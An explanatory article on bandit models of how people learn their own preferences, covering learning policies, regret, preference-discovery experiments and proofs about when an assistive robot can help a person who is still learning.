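# Multi-armed bandit models of how people update their preferences over repeated choices

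## What a bandit model says about preferences, and why it was proposed

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a person chooses repeatedly among options whose payoffs are unknown at first, and sees only the payoff of the option chosen. The name comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A gambler faces a row of machines, does not know which one pays best, and can find out only by playing them. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) identifies a 1933 paper by William R. Thompson as the first on the subject. Websites now use solutions to the problem to decide which news articles and advertisements to show.

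In a bandit model of preferences, a person is like the gambler because they do not yet know what they like. They learn by trying things and noting how good each one was, and their choices change as they gain experience. *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Pandya, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of someone who has never eaten Romanian food. They may not know how they feel about it until they visit a restaurant, and even then the meal may have been unusually good or bad.

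### The problem and its vocabulary

Each option, such as a restaurant, a comic series, or a way of arranging a desk, is called an arm. Choosing an arm yields a reward, which is how good the outcome was for the person. Each arm k has a true average reward μₖ that the person does not know. Their current guess at that average is called a value estimate. A learning policy is the rule they use to pick the next arm based on their past choices and rewards.

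The usual measure of how well a policy does is regret, the reward lost by not having chosen the best arm every time. If μ* is the average of the best arm, aₜ the arm chosen in round t, and Nₖ(T) the number of times the person chose arm k in T rounds, then

R(T) = Σₜ (μ* − μ(aₜ)) = Σₖ (μ* − μₖ) · Nₖ(T)

If one lunch place is good on 80% of days and another on 60%, each lunch at the second adds 0.2 to regret, even on a day when it is good. Regret depends on the true averages, which the person choosing doesn't know, so they can't calculate it.

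To keep regret low, a person has to both explore, trying arms to learn about them, and exploit, choosing the arm that looks best so far. Too little exploration leaves good arms undiscovered, and too much means eating lunch at places the person already has reason to avoid. A weak standard for balancing the two is consistency, which requires average regret per round, R(T)/T, to go to zero in the long run. A consistent person may keep making mistakes forever, provided the mistakes become rare enough. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019), which adds a helpful robot to the problem, starts from this standard.

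### Learning policies, tried on six lunches

Suppose a person has eaten four lunches at place A, three of them good, and two at place B, one of them good. The most recent lunch was the bad one at B. A good lunch counts as 1 and a bad one as 0. Where does the person go next?

The greedy policy takes the arm with the highest average so far, which means A, at 0.75 against 0.50. *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) explains that greedy regret generally grows in proportion to T, because one poor early result can make the best arm look worse than it is, and the person then never goes back to correct the mistake. Suppose newcomers already know a lunch place that is good three days in five, and they try another that is good four days in five. One in five of them gets a bad first lunch there, records an average of zero for the place, and never returns.

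An ε-greedy person takes the best-looking arm with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks at random among all the arms. With ε = 0.1 and two places, they choose A, the better-looking one, 95% of the time. The random picks give underrated arms another chance, but if ε is constant, they continue at the same rate forever, and *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) gives only a linear bound on regret for this case. If ε instead shrinks at a suitable rate, roughly as one over the number of rounds, regret grows only with the logarithm of time.

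Upper confidence bound (UCB) policies replace blind randomness with a bonus for ignorance. In the version that Pandya and colleagues use, the person tries every arm once and from then on takes whichever has the highest value of

average reward + √(2 ln n / nᵢ)

where n is the number of choices so far and nᵢ the number that went to arm i. With n = 6, A scores 0.75 + 0.95 = 1.70 and B scores 0.50 + 1.34 = 1.84. The person goes back to B, the place that has just served them a bad lunch, because two visits are too few to write it off.

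Thompson sampling, the method of the 1933 paper, replaces the value estimate with a probability distribution. *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2011) describes the standard form for rewards of 0 or 1. The person begins by treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After S good and F bad results, their belief about an arm is a Beta distribution with parameters S + 1 and F + 1, which gives Beta(4, 2) for A and Beta(2, 2) for B. They draw one plausible success rate from each distribution and choose the arm with the higher draw. The chance that they choose B is 2/7, or about 29%. As results accumulate, the distributions narrow and the person chooses the worse arm less often.

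Win-stay-lose-shift needs almost no memory. The person repeats an arm after a good result and leaves it after a bad one, so after the bad lunch at B they go to A. They ignore A's record of three good lunches in four, and would go to A even if all four had been terrible. *Foraging models explain human exploration in uncertain tasks* classes the rule as "value-free" for that reason.

The Gittins index, named after the statistician John Gittins, gives the best possible policy for a narrower problem, in which the person has definite starting beliefs about the arms and discounts future rewards by a fixed factor each round. An arm's index is the guaranteed payment per round at which the person would be indifferent between taking the payment from now on and playing the arm first, with the right to switch to the payment at any time. A little-known arm has an index above its expected reward because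 the person can drop it if it disappoints. On the lunch record, with the same even-handed starting beliefs as in Thompson sampling, the index favours A at any discount rate, because A's record is B's plus two more good lunches and a good result always raises the index. UCB favours B because those two extra lunches raised A's average by 0.25 but cut its bonus by 0.39.

Psychologists who fit models to people's choices tend to use something plainer. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, set out the delta rule, also called the Rescorla-Wagner rule, in which the person moves the value estimate Q of the chosen arm part of the way towards the latest reward r:

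Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. The person then chooses arm k with the softmax probability exp(βQₖ) / Σᵢ exp(βQᵢ). At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they choose the arm with the highest estimate almost every time. If α falls as one over the number of visits, Q is the ordinary average. If α stays constant, recent lunches count for more, so the order of lunches matters. For example, if both places start at zero and α = 0.5, a good lunch followed by a bad one leaves B at 0.25. A ends at 0.88 if its one bad lunch came first and at 0.44 if it came last. With β = 2, the chance of choosing A is 78% in the first case and 59% in the second.

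Over many rounds, the policies differ greatly in regret. Wilson and Collins use the example of two slot machines that pay out 20% and 80% of the time, played 1,000 times. A win-stay-lose-shift player spends a fifth of all rounds on the bad machine, for an expected regret of about 120, and this regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. For these machines, the UCB bound that Agrawal and Goyal quote limits expected regret to about 95 after 1,000 rounds and 125 after 10,000. They were the first to prove that Thompson sampling's regret also grows logarithmically. UCB and Thompson sampling are therefore consistent, while greedy, constant ε-greedy and win-stay-lose-shift are not.

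### Why noisy optimality fails for a learner

Two people with the same tastes and the same record of lunches may therefore choose differently between A and B, depending on policies that an observer can't see. This makes it hard to infer people's tastes from their behaviour, which is the main reason Chan and colleagues proposed the bandit model.

The established methods for inferring preferences from behaviour are inverse reinforcement learning and inverse optimal control. A machine observes what a person does, but not how much they enjoy it, and looks for preferences that would make the behaviour sensible. This requires an assumption about how preferences produce behaviour, and the standard one is noisy optimality, which means that the person already knows what they like and departs from it only by random error. Recommender systems often rely on a similar assumption. Pandya and colleagues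 point out that a system that scores itself by whether users accept its recommendations assumes that users know what they want.

Under noisy optimality, preferences are easy to infer. Each choice is an independent draw from the same distribution, the person picks the best arm most often, and errors average out over many observations. None of this holds for someone who is still learning which arm is best. Suppose the diner who had one bad lunch at the better place and never returned has now eaten a hundred lunches, 99 of them at the worse place. An observer who assumes noisy optimality will be almost certain that the diner prefers the worse place, and will become surer after another hundred lunches. Chan and colleagues describe learners' mistakes as "stateful and self-reinforcing", whereas noisy optimality assumes that mistakes are random and independent.

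Exploration can also mislead an observer. When the UCB diner goes back to B, the diner appears to prefer B, although the diner's own estimate of B is the lower of the two. Chan and colleagues use the example of someone trying out different ways to organise a desk. A robot that assumes the person likes each arrangement will infer the wrong preferences. If it recognises the arrangements as experiments, it has a better chance of understanding what the person wants, and could also suggest a layout the person would never have tried alone.

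An ε-greedy learner and a noisily optimal person can still look alike, because both choose a favourite most of the time and something else now and then. The learner's favourite is the arm that has looked best so far, while the noisily optimal person's is the arm that is actually best. With enough exploration these become the same arm, and noisy optimality becomes a reasonable approximation. The case against it is strongest for people new to a set of options and for things they choose rarely.

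### Adaptive utility and preference discovery

Economists proposed much earlier that people learn their own preferences. Standard decision theory assumes that each person knows their utility function, a numerical scale of how much they value each outcome. In 1975 Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot dropped that assumption in a theory they called adaptive utility. In this theory, a person expects to like something by a certain amount, compares that expectation with how much they did like it, and revises it by Bayes's rule. In *Sequential decision making with adaptive utility*, a doctoral thesis that develops the theory, Houlding (2008) asks why anyone would test-drive a car, or why firms would hand out free samples, if buyers already knew their own tastes.

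In Houlding's formulation, the person is unsure of their "state of mind" θ, which fixes their true preferences, and values a reward r at its average utility over the states they consider possible, Σ P(θ) · u(r | θ). For a single decision, this uncertainty changes nothing, since the person acts on expected preferences. With repeated decisions, it can be better to start with an option that looks worse, because the person will learn from it. Cyert and DeGroot (1987), in *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility*, call such exploration a form of investment whose return is information.

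To average utilities across the states of mind they might end up in, a person needs some way to compare how good an outcome would feel in each. Utility scales have no natural unit, so tripling all the utilities in one state leaves the preferences in that state unchanged. But Houlding gives an example with two equally likely states in which this tripling reverses the best decision. A bandit model avoids the problem by assuming that every reward comes in the same units, which is safe for points or money but less clearly safe for enjoyment.

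Cooke (2017), in *Preference discovery and experimentation*, shows how this kind of learning complicates economists' practice of inferring preferences directly from choices. Alice knows how she feels about the bus, has never tried Uber, and suspects that the bus is better. One morning she takes the bus, expecting to start a new job the next day and walk to work from then on. That day she learns that she will stay in her current job for a few more weeks, and she takes an Uber home. She switches because finding out whether she prefers Uber can now help her choose on later trips, although her two choices seem to contradict each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bus is worth 5 to her and that Uber is worth 8 with probability 0.3 and 2 otherwise, or 3.8 on average. Trying Uber once gives her 1.2 less than the bus on average. Afterwards she can take whichever is better, which raises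 the average value of each later trip from 5 to 5.9. Trying Uber is therefore worthwhile if she will make at least two more trips after it.

Cooke's Alice learns her taste exactly from one ride, whereas a bandit model allows for an unrepresentative first experience and follows the person over many rounds. Houlding describes an early test on real purchases, in which Tülin Erdem and Michael Keane analysed three years of detergent purchases by about 3,000 American households. A model of shoppers who consider what they will learn from a purchase fitted slightly better than one of shoppers who consider only the current purchase. The result therefore gives only modest support to the idea that shoppers experiment to inform later choices.

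Charles Plott gave the idea its best-known name in economics, the discovered preference hypothesis, in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019), in *Preference Discovery*, took it as their premise and asked which tastes a person would never discover. They had 646 online participants buy fictional fruits over 10 or 20 rounds. Each fruit was worth a fixed number of points, which participants could convert to money at the end. Participants saw only a noisy guess at a fruit's value until they had bought it once, and then they saw the true value. Bread, which had a known value of 65 points, was always available to buy.

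Participants reversed earlier choices mostly in the early rounds. In the 20-round games, they discovered nearly one new value per round in rounds 2 to 6, but a new one in fewer than one in ten rounds by rounds 15 to 18. About half of them never tried every fruit. The fruits they left untried were worth about 15 points more on average than they believed, because people discover that they have overrated a fruit when they buy it, but don't buy the fruits they underrate.

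The experimenters imposed the ignorance, so these figures show how people explore when they do not know their tastes, but not how often that happens outside the laboratory. In 21% of choices, participants bought a fruit when they could have had another that they knew was worth more, so a realistic model probably needs both learning and error.

Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2025), in *A Theory of Preference Discovery*, reach the general result that choices eventually stabilise, but not necessarily at the person's true preferences. Steady habits are therefore weak evidence that someone knows what they like. A rational person can also get stuck this way. The earlier paper cites a proof by Monica Brezzi and Tze Leung Lai that discounting the future is enough to leave learning in a bandit problem incomplete.

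German university admissions provide some evidence that people do not already know their own preferences. *Preference Discovery in University Admissions* reports that applicants accept early offers more often than later ones, even though the early offers do not expire and are no more desirable. This pattern fits applicants for whom working out what they want takes effort. However, they do this before enrolling anywhere, so the finding supports the idea that people do not know their preferences more directly than the idea that they learn them by trial.

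### Learning about a taste and changing it

All these models of learning assume that tastes stay fixed. In the bandit problem as Agrawal and Goyal state it, the rewards from an arm are independent draws from one fixed distribution, whatever else the person has played. The tenth lunch at A is as likely to be good as the first, and only the person's estimate of its value changes. Taste change is a change in the rewards themselves, such as satiation, where repeated exposure to the same thing makes it less enjoyable, or its opposite, the acquired taste.

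The philosophers Strohmaier and Messerli draw a similar distinction in *Preference Change*, between preferences that change because a person has learned something and preferences that change fundamentally, without new information. They argue that fundamental change is real, but allow that a traditionalist might deny it and attribute every apparent case to new information. Houlding separates adaptive utility from "evolving" utility on the same principle, and uses the distinction to challenge Cyert and DeGroot's suggestion that learning explains fads. Houlding thinks it more likely that fads come from changes in what people actually enjoy.

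Someone learning about fixed tastes under a consistent policy switches often at first and then less and less, whereas someone whose tastes change can keep switching indefinitely. *A Note on Endogenous Preferences and Adaptive Economizing* (Day, 1986) shows that when preferences depend on experience and prices adjust, a sequence of rational choices can cycle or wander without ever repeating, and suggests that this could explain both ordinary variety and addictive binges. But choices alone cannot show whether a person's tastes are fixed or changing. A diner with fixed tastes who follows a win-stay-lose-shift rule also switches forever. A constant learning rate in the delta rule suits drifting tastes and wastes old evidence when tastes are fixed, but a person may use one in either case.

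Ratings are more informative, provided people give them after the experience and report what they felt. If tastes are fixed, a person's predictions of how much they will like an arm should change with experience, but their average rating of that arm should not. Ratings fall with repetition if the person gets tired of the arm, and rise if they acquire a taste for it. People's ratings of comics, for example, depend on the order in which they see them, which would not happen if tastes were fixed.

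The comparison can easily mislead when people choose for themselves what to repeat. Suppose a restaurant is good half the time, with good meals rated 1 and bad meals rated 0, and diners return only if their first meal was good. Among those who return, the average rating falls from 1 on the first visit to 0.5 on the second. The drop looks like satiation even though nobody's taste has changed. Ratings pooled over all restaurants can also rise without any change in taste, because diners stop going to the bad ones. An experimenter can avoid both errors by deciding in advance what each person will try and in what order.

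## What can be proved about helping a person who is still learning

Someone who is still learning what they like can settle on the wrong option. For example, a diner might have one bad lunch at the better of two restaurants and never go back. A helper could send the diner back, but doesn't know which restaurant is better either, and can find out only from what the diner chooses or asks for. Chan and colleagues stated this as a mathematical problem, the assistive multi-armed bandit, and proved several results about when a robot can help.

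### The assistive multi-armed bandit

The problem grew out of the assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) defined in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In this game, a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function. Chan (2026), in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, recalls thinking it strange to assume that people know their own reward function.

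In the assistive bandit, neither the person nor the robot knows at first how good the arms are. Each round has three steps:

1. The person suggests an arm, going by the arms pulled so far and the rewards that followed.
2. The robot pulls an arm, going by the suggestions and pulls so far. It may follow the latest suggestion or override it.
3. The person sees which arm the robot pulled and experiences the reward. The robot never sees the reward.

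Suppose a robot orders a person's lunch each day. One day the person asks for restaurant A, but the robot orders from restaurant B, and the person eats that lunch. The robot can judge how good it was only from what the person requests on later days. Regret depends on the lunches the person eats, not on the ones they request.

A robot that carries out every suggestion the person makes leaves them exactly as well off as they would be alone. No robot can do better than the best learning policy for an ordinary bandit, because the person's suggestions cannot contain more information about the arms than the rewards do. The propositions concern what a robot can achieve between these limits.

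Finding the best robot for a given person is difficult, even for a designer who knows the person's learning policy. In an assistance game, the robot needs a probability distribution over the person's rewards, but in the assistive bandit, as Chan explains, it needs one over the person's own probability distribution. The proofs avoid this difficulty by using simple robots, most of which only count suggestions.

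Chan writes that almost no one in AI safety built on the paper, mainly because assistance games never caught on and were too hard to apply to large models. Theoretical work on the original game has continued, and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first efficient algorithms with guarantees for playing it repeatedly. In the long run, the human and the assistant together earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned.

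Their assumptions are almost the reverse of those in the assistive bandit, since their human knows the current preference in every round and their assistant sees the rewards. Preferences may change from round to round, but only in a sequence fixed before play begins, so the guarantee does not cover preferences that change in response to the assistant's actions.

### Robots that count suggestions

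Proposition 1 covers a noisily optimal person, whose suggestions are independent draws that favour the best arm. The robot pulls the arm that the person has suggested most often so far. If the person suggests the best arm with probability f* and a worse arm i with probability fᵢ, expected regret over any number of rounds is at most

Σᵢ (μ* − μᵢ) / (√f* − √fᵢ)²

where the sum runs over the worse arms. The robot pulls a worse arm only if that arm has at least as many suggestions as the best one. A Chernoff bound, which limits how far random counts stray from their averages, puts the chance of this after t rounds at no more than exp(−t(√f* − √fᵢ)²). These chances shrink by a constant factor each round, so they have a finite sum.

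If two lunch places are good on 80% and 60% of days, and a person suggests the better one nine times in ten, the bound on regret is 0.5, or two and a half lunches at the worse place, however long the arrangement lasts. If the person suggests the better place only six times in ten, the bound rises to 9.9, or about 50 lunches. Helping someone who knows what they like is therefore easier than finding out what you like yourself, because in an ordinary bandit problem every policy has regret that grows at least logarithmically over time for some values of the arms.

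Proposition 2 drops the assumption that the person knows the best arm. The person need only be noisily greedy, meaning they suggest the arm with the highest average so far more often than any other. The robot reserves certain rounds for each arm and pulls that arm in those rounds, whatever the person suggests. The reserved rounds continue indefinitely but make up a shrinking share of all rounds. In the other rounds, the robot pulls the arm that the person has suggested most often.

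With two lunch places, for instance, the robot could order from A in rounds 1, 9, 25 and later odd squares, and from B in rounds 4, 16, 36 and later even squares. That reserves 100 of the first 10,000 rounds, or 1%. Because the person keeps eating at both places, their averages approach the true ones. Eventually the better place permanently has the higher average, the person suggests it most often, and its count overtakes the other's. Average regret then goes to zero, so the pair is consistent.

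This robot never works out what any reward was. It does the exploring that the person might neglect, and the person judges the results. Counting the person's suggestions also filters out their random errors. However, the robot never stops ordering lunches from the worse place, though it does so less and less often. The proof assumes that the person compares averages, so it doesn't cover someone who follows win-stay-lose-shift, which ignores them.

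Proposition 3 is again about the robot with no reserved rounds, which always pulls the most frequent suggestion, but the suggestions no longer have to be independent draws. If the person suggests the best arm most often, its count eventually becomes and stays the highest. From then on the robot always pulls the best arm, so the pair is again consistent. This makes copying the most frequent suggestion a natural design for helping someone who knows what they like.

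### The lock-in example

In Proposition 4, Chan and colleagues prove that the same robot can fail with a greedy learner. Their bandit has two arms, and the person knows the average payoff of only one. Suppose the known arm pays 0.45 on average, while the unknown arm pays 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise 0. The person starts by treating every success rate for the unknown arm as equally likely, so their first estimate is 0.5. If the person has suggested both arms equally often, the robot follows the latest suggestion.

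In round 1, the person suggests the unknown arm because they estimate its value at 0.5, above the known arm's 0.45, and the robot pulls it. With probability 0.2, the result is bad. The person's estimate then falls to 1/3, and they suggest the known arm in round 2. Each arm now has one suggestion, so the robot follows the latest and pulls the known arm. The person learns nothing about the unknown arm from this pull, so they suggest the known arm again in round 3. The known arm now leads by two suggestions to one, and its lead grows in every later round.

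The pair now loses 0.8 − 0.45 = 0.35 in every round from now on. Since this happens with probability 0.2, expected regret is at least 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.07 per round, or about 70 over 1,000 rounds, so average regret cannot go to zero. The general proof has the same two steps. It shows that once the suggestion and the pull both fall on the known arm in the same round, neither ever changes, and that this happens with positive probability.

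In this example, the robot fails to fix a problem the person already had. A greedy person gets stuck on the known arm about 25% of the time alone and about 21% of the time with the robot. The robot helps slightly because its count of old suggestions can keep it on the unknown arm for a while after the person has given up on that arm. If the first result is good and the next two are bad, the person alone never tries the unknown arm again, whereas the robot pulls it at least twice more. The robot from Proposition 2 would always come back to the unknown arm. After one bad result, a good result on the next visit would raise the person's estimate to 0.5, and they would then prefer the unknown arm.

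Failures of this kind are common among learners who explore too little. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, studied a sequence of people choosing between two arms with rewards of 0 or 1. Each person chooses for a few rounds, sees everyone's earlier results, and plans optimally for their own rounds. In every version of the problem, the group has some chance of abandoning the better arm for good, and expected regret grows in proportion to time. The sequence could also represent one person who plans ahead within each burst of activity but not from one burst to the next, so looking a few choices ahead is not enough to prevent lock-in.

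Greedy learners do better if they know how the arms are related. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) gives an exact condition: greedy learning succeeds if a worse arm's average reward is always enough to identify it as worse. It can fail if there is a "decoy", a set of averages in which a worse arm keeps its true average but is the best arm. In the lock-in example, any set of averages that puts the unknown arm below 0.45 is a decoy. If the person knew that one of the arms averaged at least 0.8, no decoy would exist, and they would never settle for 0.45.

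### A poor learner who is easy to help

Proposition 5 pairs the robot with a win-stay-lose-shift person in a problem where every reward is 0 or 1. A robot that knows this policy can work out every reward by comparing its last pull with the person's next suggestion. For example, if the robot ordered lunch from B yesterday, the lunch was good if the person asks for B again today and bad if they ask for anything else.

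The robot has this information before it next chooses, so it is in the same position as a learner who sees the rewards directly. It can follow any learning policy, including the best one for the problem. For example, if it applies UCB to the rewards it has worked out, the pair's regret grows only logarithmically, even if the person's regret when acting alone would grow in proportion to time.

In this arrangement, the suggestions work as feedback on results, not as requests. Chan and colleagues point out that the person could just as well suggest one particular arm after every good result and another after every bad one, regardless of which arm had produced it. The person would then be giving a thumbs up or thumbs down and leaving the learning to the robot.

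The result depends on rewards having only two possible values. If lunches can be good to different degrees, a person's request to stay or leave shows only whether the last lunch was good enough for them. The place that most often serves a good enough lunch may not have the highest average reward.

### How much the suggestions must reveal

Proposition 6 states how informative any person's suggestions must be for a robot to find the best arm. The measure is mutual information, the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If N arms are equally likely to be the best, identifying the best one takes log₂ N bits. Suppose the robot pulls a wrong arm in round t with probability at most f. Then the mutual information between the best arm and all the suggestions up to that round must be at least

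(1 − f) log₂ N − 1 bits.

The proof uses Fano's inequality, which implies that if clues leave a lot of uncertainty about the answer, anyone who guesses from them must often be wrong. Here the clues are the suggestions, and the guess is the arm the robot pulls.

With four arms and an error probability of 0.1, the bound is 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 bits, out of the 2 bits needed to identify the best arm. With two arms and an error probability of f, it is (1 − f) − 1 = −f. This is never above zero, so the bound places no requirement on the suggestions, even though a robot cannot find the better of two arms from suggestions unrelated to which is better.

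The bound is empty for two arms because the proof rounds generously. It replaces the uncertainty about whether the robot is wrong, H(f) = −f log₂ f − (1 − f) log₂(1 − f), with its highest possible value of 1 bit. Without the rounding, Fano's inequality requires at least

log₂ N − f log₂(N − 1) − H(f) bits.

At f = 0.1, this comes to 1.37 bits for four arms and 0.53 bits for two.

To keep regret logarithmic, the probability of a wrong pull in round t has to fall roughly as 1/t. By the sharper bound, the person's suggestions must eventually identify the best arm completely. This depends partly on the robot, because the person can't learn about arms the robot never pulls. Chan and colleagues conclude that a robot that always pulls its current best guess cannot achieve logarithmic regret.

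Corollary 7 applies the same bound to the person's experience. Their suggestions depend on which arm is best only through their past pulls and rewards, so the suggestions must carry at least as much information about those experiences as about the best arm. No robot can find the best lunch place for someone who asks for A every day out of habit or who picks at random. Meeting the bound is necessary, but it does not guarantee that a robot can help.

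### Why a worse learner can be easier to help

Good learners combine many results before they choose, which makes each result harder to detect in their suggestions. In the earlier record, three of four lunches at A were good, as was one of two at B. If the robot now orders from A, and the lunch is equally likely to be good or bad, a greedy person will ask for A next either way. A's average will be 0.80 or 0.60, against 0.50 for B, so the robot can't tell from the suggestion whether the lunch was good.

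A person who follows Thompson sampling asks for B next 23% of the time after a good lunch and 40% of the time after a bad one. This gives the robot about 0.03 bits of information about the lunch, compared with a full bit from a win-stay-lose-shift person. Over many rounds, greedy and Thompson-sampling people also reveal which arm they think is best, but the robot has to wait longer. Chan and colleagues also found in simulations that people with more informative learning policies had lower regret when a robot helped them.

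Something similar holds for people who already know what they want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that acting as you would alone is not always the best way to act when a robot is watching. In their example, a person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

If θ is 0.52, a human working alone should make two paperclips. A robot that expects this behaviour learns only that the human prefers paperclips, and makes 90 of them, for a total reward of 47.8. If the human instead makes one of each, and the robot infers that the two are almost equally valuable, it makes 50 of each and the total is 51. The human's own output is worth 0.04 less, but the robot's is worth 3.2 more. The human does this deliberately to inform the robot, while a person who follows win-stay-lose-shift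 informs it unintentionally.

The better someone learns, the less they reveal to an observer who only watches. In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) tried to estimate the average reward of each arm from a learner's choices alone. If the learner is expected to pull a worse arm n times, no method can guarantee an expected error below 1/(16√n) for that arm. With two arms, this bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the learner's regret.

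A learner with logarithmic regret pulls a worse arm a number of times proportional to log T, where T is the number of rounds. Halving the minimum error takes four times as many pulls of that arm, so T must rise to its fourth power, for example from 1,000 rounds to a trillion.

Exploration must also respond to rewards to reveal anything about them. Guo and colleagues give the example of a learner who picks at random for a fixed period and then always chooses the arm that looked best. This learner explores a great deal, but the random choices show nothing about the rewards. The final choice shows which arm looked best, but not by how much.

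In *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) try to recover the learner's value estimates rather than the true rewards. They infer the gaps between these estimates from the probabilities with which the learner chooses each arm. Once people have nearly settled on a favourite, an observer can learn very little from their choices about how strongly they prefer it, because a small error in the probability then causes a large error in the inferred gap. In one version, there are two arms and the learner is equally uncertain about both. If the learner chooses the favourite 60% of the time and the observer puts this at 61%, the inferred gap changes by only 0.05 standard deviations of the learner's uncertainty. If the true figure is 98% and the observer puts it at 99%, the gap changes by 0.55.

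The robot in the assistive bandit has an advantage over these observers because it can pull neglected arms itself and see whether the person's suggestions change.

### When the person's choices take effect

Proposition 5 holds because the robot can ignore the person's suggestions. If the win-stay-lose-shift person has a bad lunch at the better place and asks to go somewhere else, the robot can still choose the better place. Chan and colleagues also consider two arrangements in which the person's choices always take effect. In turn-taking, the person and the robot alternate pulls. In the preemptive arrangement, the robot decides each round whether to pull an arm itself or let the person pull one, and it observes the person's choice only if it lets them pull.

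Suppose a win-stay-lose-shift person takes turns with a robot on the machines that pay out 20% and 80% of the time, and the robot already knows which is better. The person will play the bad machine on a fifth of their turns whatever the robot does, because they switch to it after the robot tries the good machine without a payout and stay on it after the robot gets a payout from the bad one. The robot should therefore always play the good machine. Regret is then 60 per 1,000 rounds, half of what it would be if the person played alone, and it keeps growing at that rate indefinitely.

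Turn-taking also weakens Proposition 2. The robot can use its own turns to explore, which is enough to help a greedy person. But it can't overrule the random choices of an ε-greedy person, which don't become rarer if ε is constant.

The preemptive arrangement gives the robot more control. The robot can let the person pull less and less often and play the arm that looks best in between, so that average regret goes to zero. However, each time it lets the person pull, the person may choose a worse arm. Chan and colleagues conclude that win-stay-lose-shift is a less attractive policy in both arrangements. The requirement in Proposition 6 still applies, because the robot has to learn which arm is best from what the person does.

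A helper who can't pull arms might pay the person to try them. *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents* (Liu and Ratliff, 2024) analyses a principal offering incentives to a person who updates value estimates and may explore at random. For independent arms, it gives an algorithm whose regret over T rounds grows at most as √T if the person never explores, and as T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, if the person does. Ignoring constants and logarithms, these bounds are 1,000 and 10,000 after a million rounds. The person's exploration makes it harder for the principal to tell what effect an incentive has had.

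### Recommending to people who can only accept or reject

Many recommender systems receive less information than the robot in the assistive bandit, because users respond to recommendations without proposing alternatives. *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) studies a system that recommends one of K arms in each round. An arm is best understood as a category, such as a type of video, because the system recommends it many times. The user accepts or rejects each recommendation, and experiences a reward only after accepting. The system observes the decision but not the reward, and tries to identify the best arm with an error probability of at most about δ.

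The user keeps a confidence interval for each arm, centred on the average reward so far. In its simplest form, the interval extends in each direction by

√(2α ln n / nᵢ)

where n is the total number of recommendations the user has accepted, nᵢ is the number accepted for arm i, and α measures the user's willingness to explore. The user rejects an arm only if its whole interval lies below that of some other arm. Accepting an arm may therefore mean that the user likes it, or merely that they don't yet know enough to rule it out. Rejections are more informative, but early ones can be mistaken.

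An interval of this width misses the true average on a given side with probability at most about n^(−α). The system cannot make the user more careful, so it can make rejections more reliable only by giving the user more experience. Yao and colleagues propose a two-phase algorithm that does this. In the first phase, it recommends one arm until the user rejects it, then moves to the next, cycling through the arms until the user has accepted about (2K/δ)^(1/α) recommendations. In the second, it repeatedly recommends whichever remaining arm the user has accepted least often, and eliminates any arm the user rejects. It returns the last arm left.

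When α = 1, the number of recommendations needed grows in proportion to 1/δ, so reducing the error probability δ from 10% to 1% multiplies it by ten. If the system could see the rewards, the number would grow only in proportion to log(1/δ), and the same reduction would double it. Yao and colleagues proved that no algorithm can substantially improve on the 1/δ growth. They constructed pairs of problems with different best arms in which, with a probability of at least 2δ, the user gives exactly the same answers until the user has accepted enough recommendations.

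Yao and colleagues also ran simulations with 1,000 random problems for each setting. With 100 arms and a target success rate of 99%, their algorithm always found the best arm, after about 20,300 recommendations on average. Track-and-Stop, a leading algorithm designed for feedback that doesn't change as the user learns, took about 27,500 and succeeded 93% of the time. With 20 arms, Track-and-Stop was faster, at about 3,200 recommendations against 4,000, but its success rate of 95% was below the target. After Yao and colleagues changed their algorithm to require several rejections before eliminating an arm, it also met its targets in tests where users answered at random a tenth of the time.

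These numbers are too large for most real users, even if the arms are categories. Large catalogues become more manageable if experience with one item helps a user judge similar ones. Yao, Li and colleagues (2022) studied such a case in *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations*. Their system offers two items at a time and sees only which one the user picks. A user who underrates the best item may keep turning it down, much as in the lock-in example.

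Their algorithm accounts for how reliable the user's choices are likely to be, given what the user has tried. Over T rounds, its regret grows at most as T^(1/2 + γ), apart from logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the number of item features. The exponent γ is larger for users whose estimates converge more slowly or who respond more strongly to uncertainty. Ignoring the other factors, the bound after 10,000 rounds is 100 for γ = 0 and 1,000 for γ = 0.25. At γ = 0.5 it equals the number of rounds, 10,000, because the user's estimates may never converge, which would leave the system with no reliable choices to learn from.

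## Simulated learners and the cost of a wrong model of the person

The propositions about the assistive bandit mostly concern the long run, or a robot with an exact model of how the person learns. Chan and colleagues simulated people choosing among four arms for 50 rounds to measure how much a robot can help over a short run, and how much a mistaken assumption about the person reduces that help. Every reward was 0 or 1, and each arm's success rate was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

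In such a problem, the best of the four arms succeeds 80% of the time on average. Always choosing it would earn about 40 rewards in 50 rounds, while choosing at random would earn about 25, for a regret of 15.

Five of the simulated people were learners, each with a different strategy: ε-greedy (ε = 0.1), win-stay-lose-shift, Thompson sampling, the Gittins index, or the upper credible limit (UCL), a noisy variant of UCB that researchers use to model human choices. A sixth person was noisily optimal, knowing the success rates but choosing at random as often as the ε-greedy learner.

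### Inferring preferences from five choices

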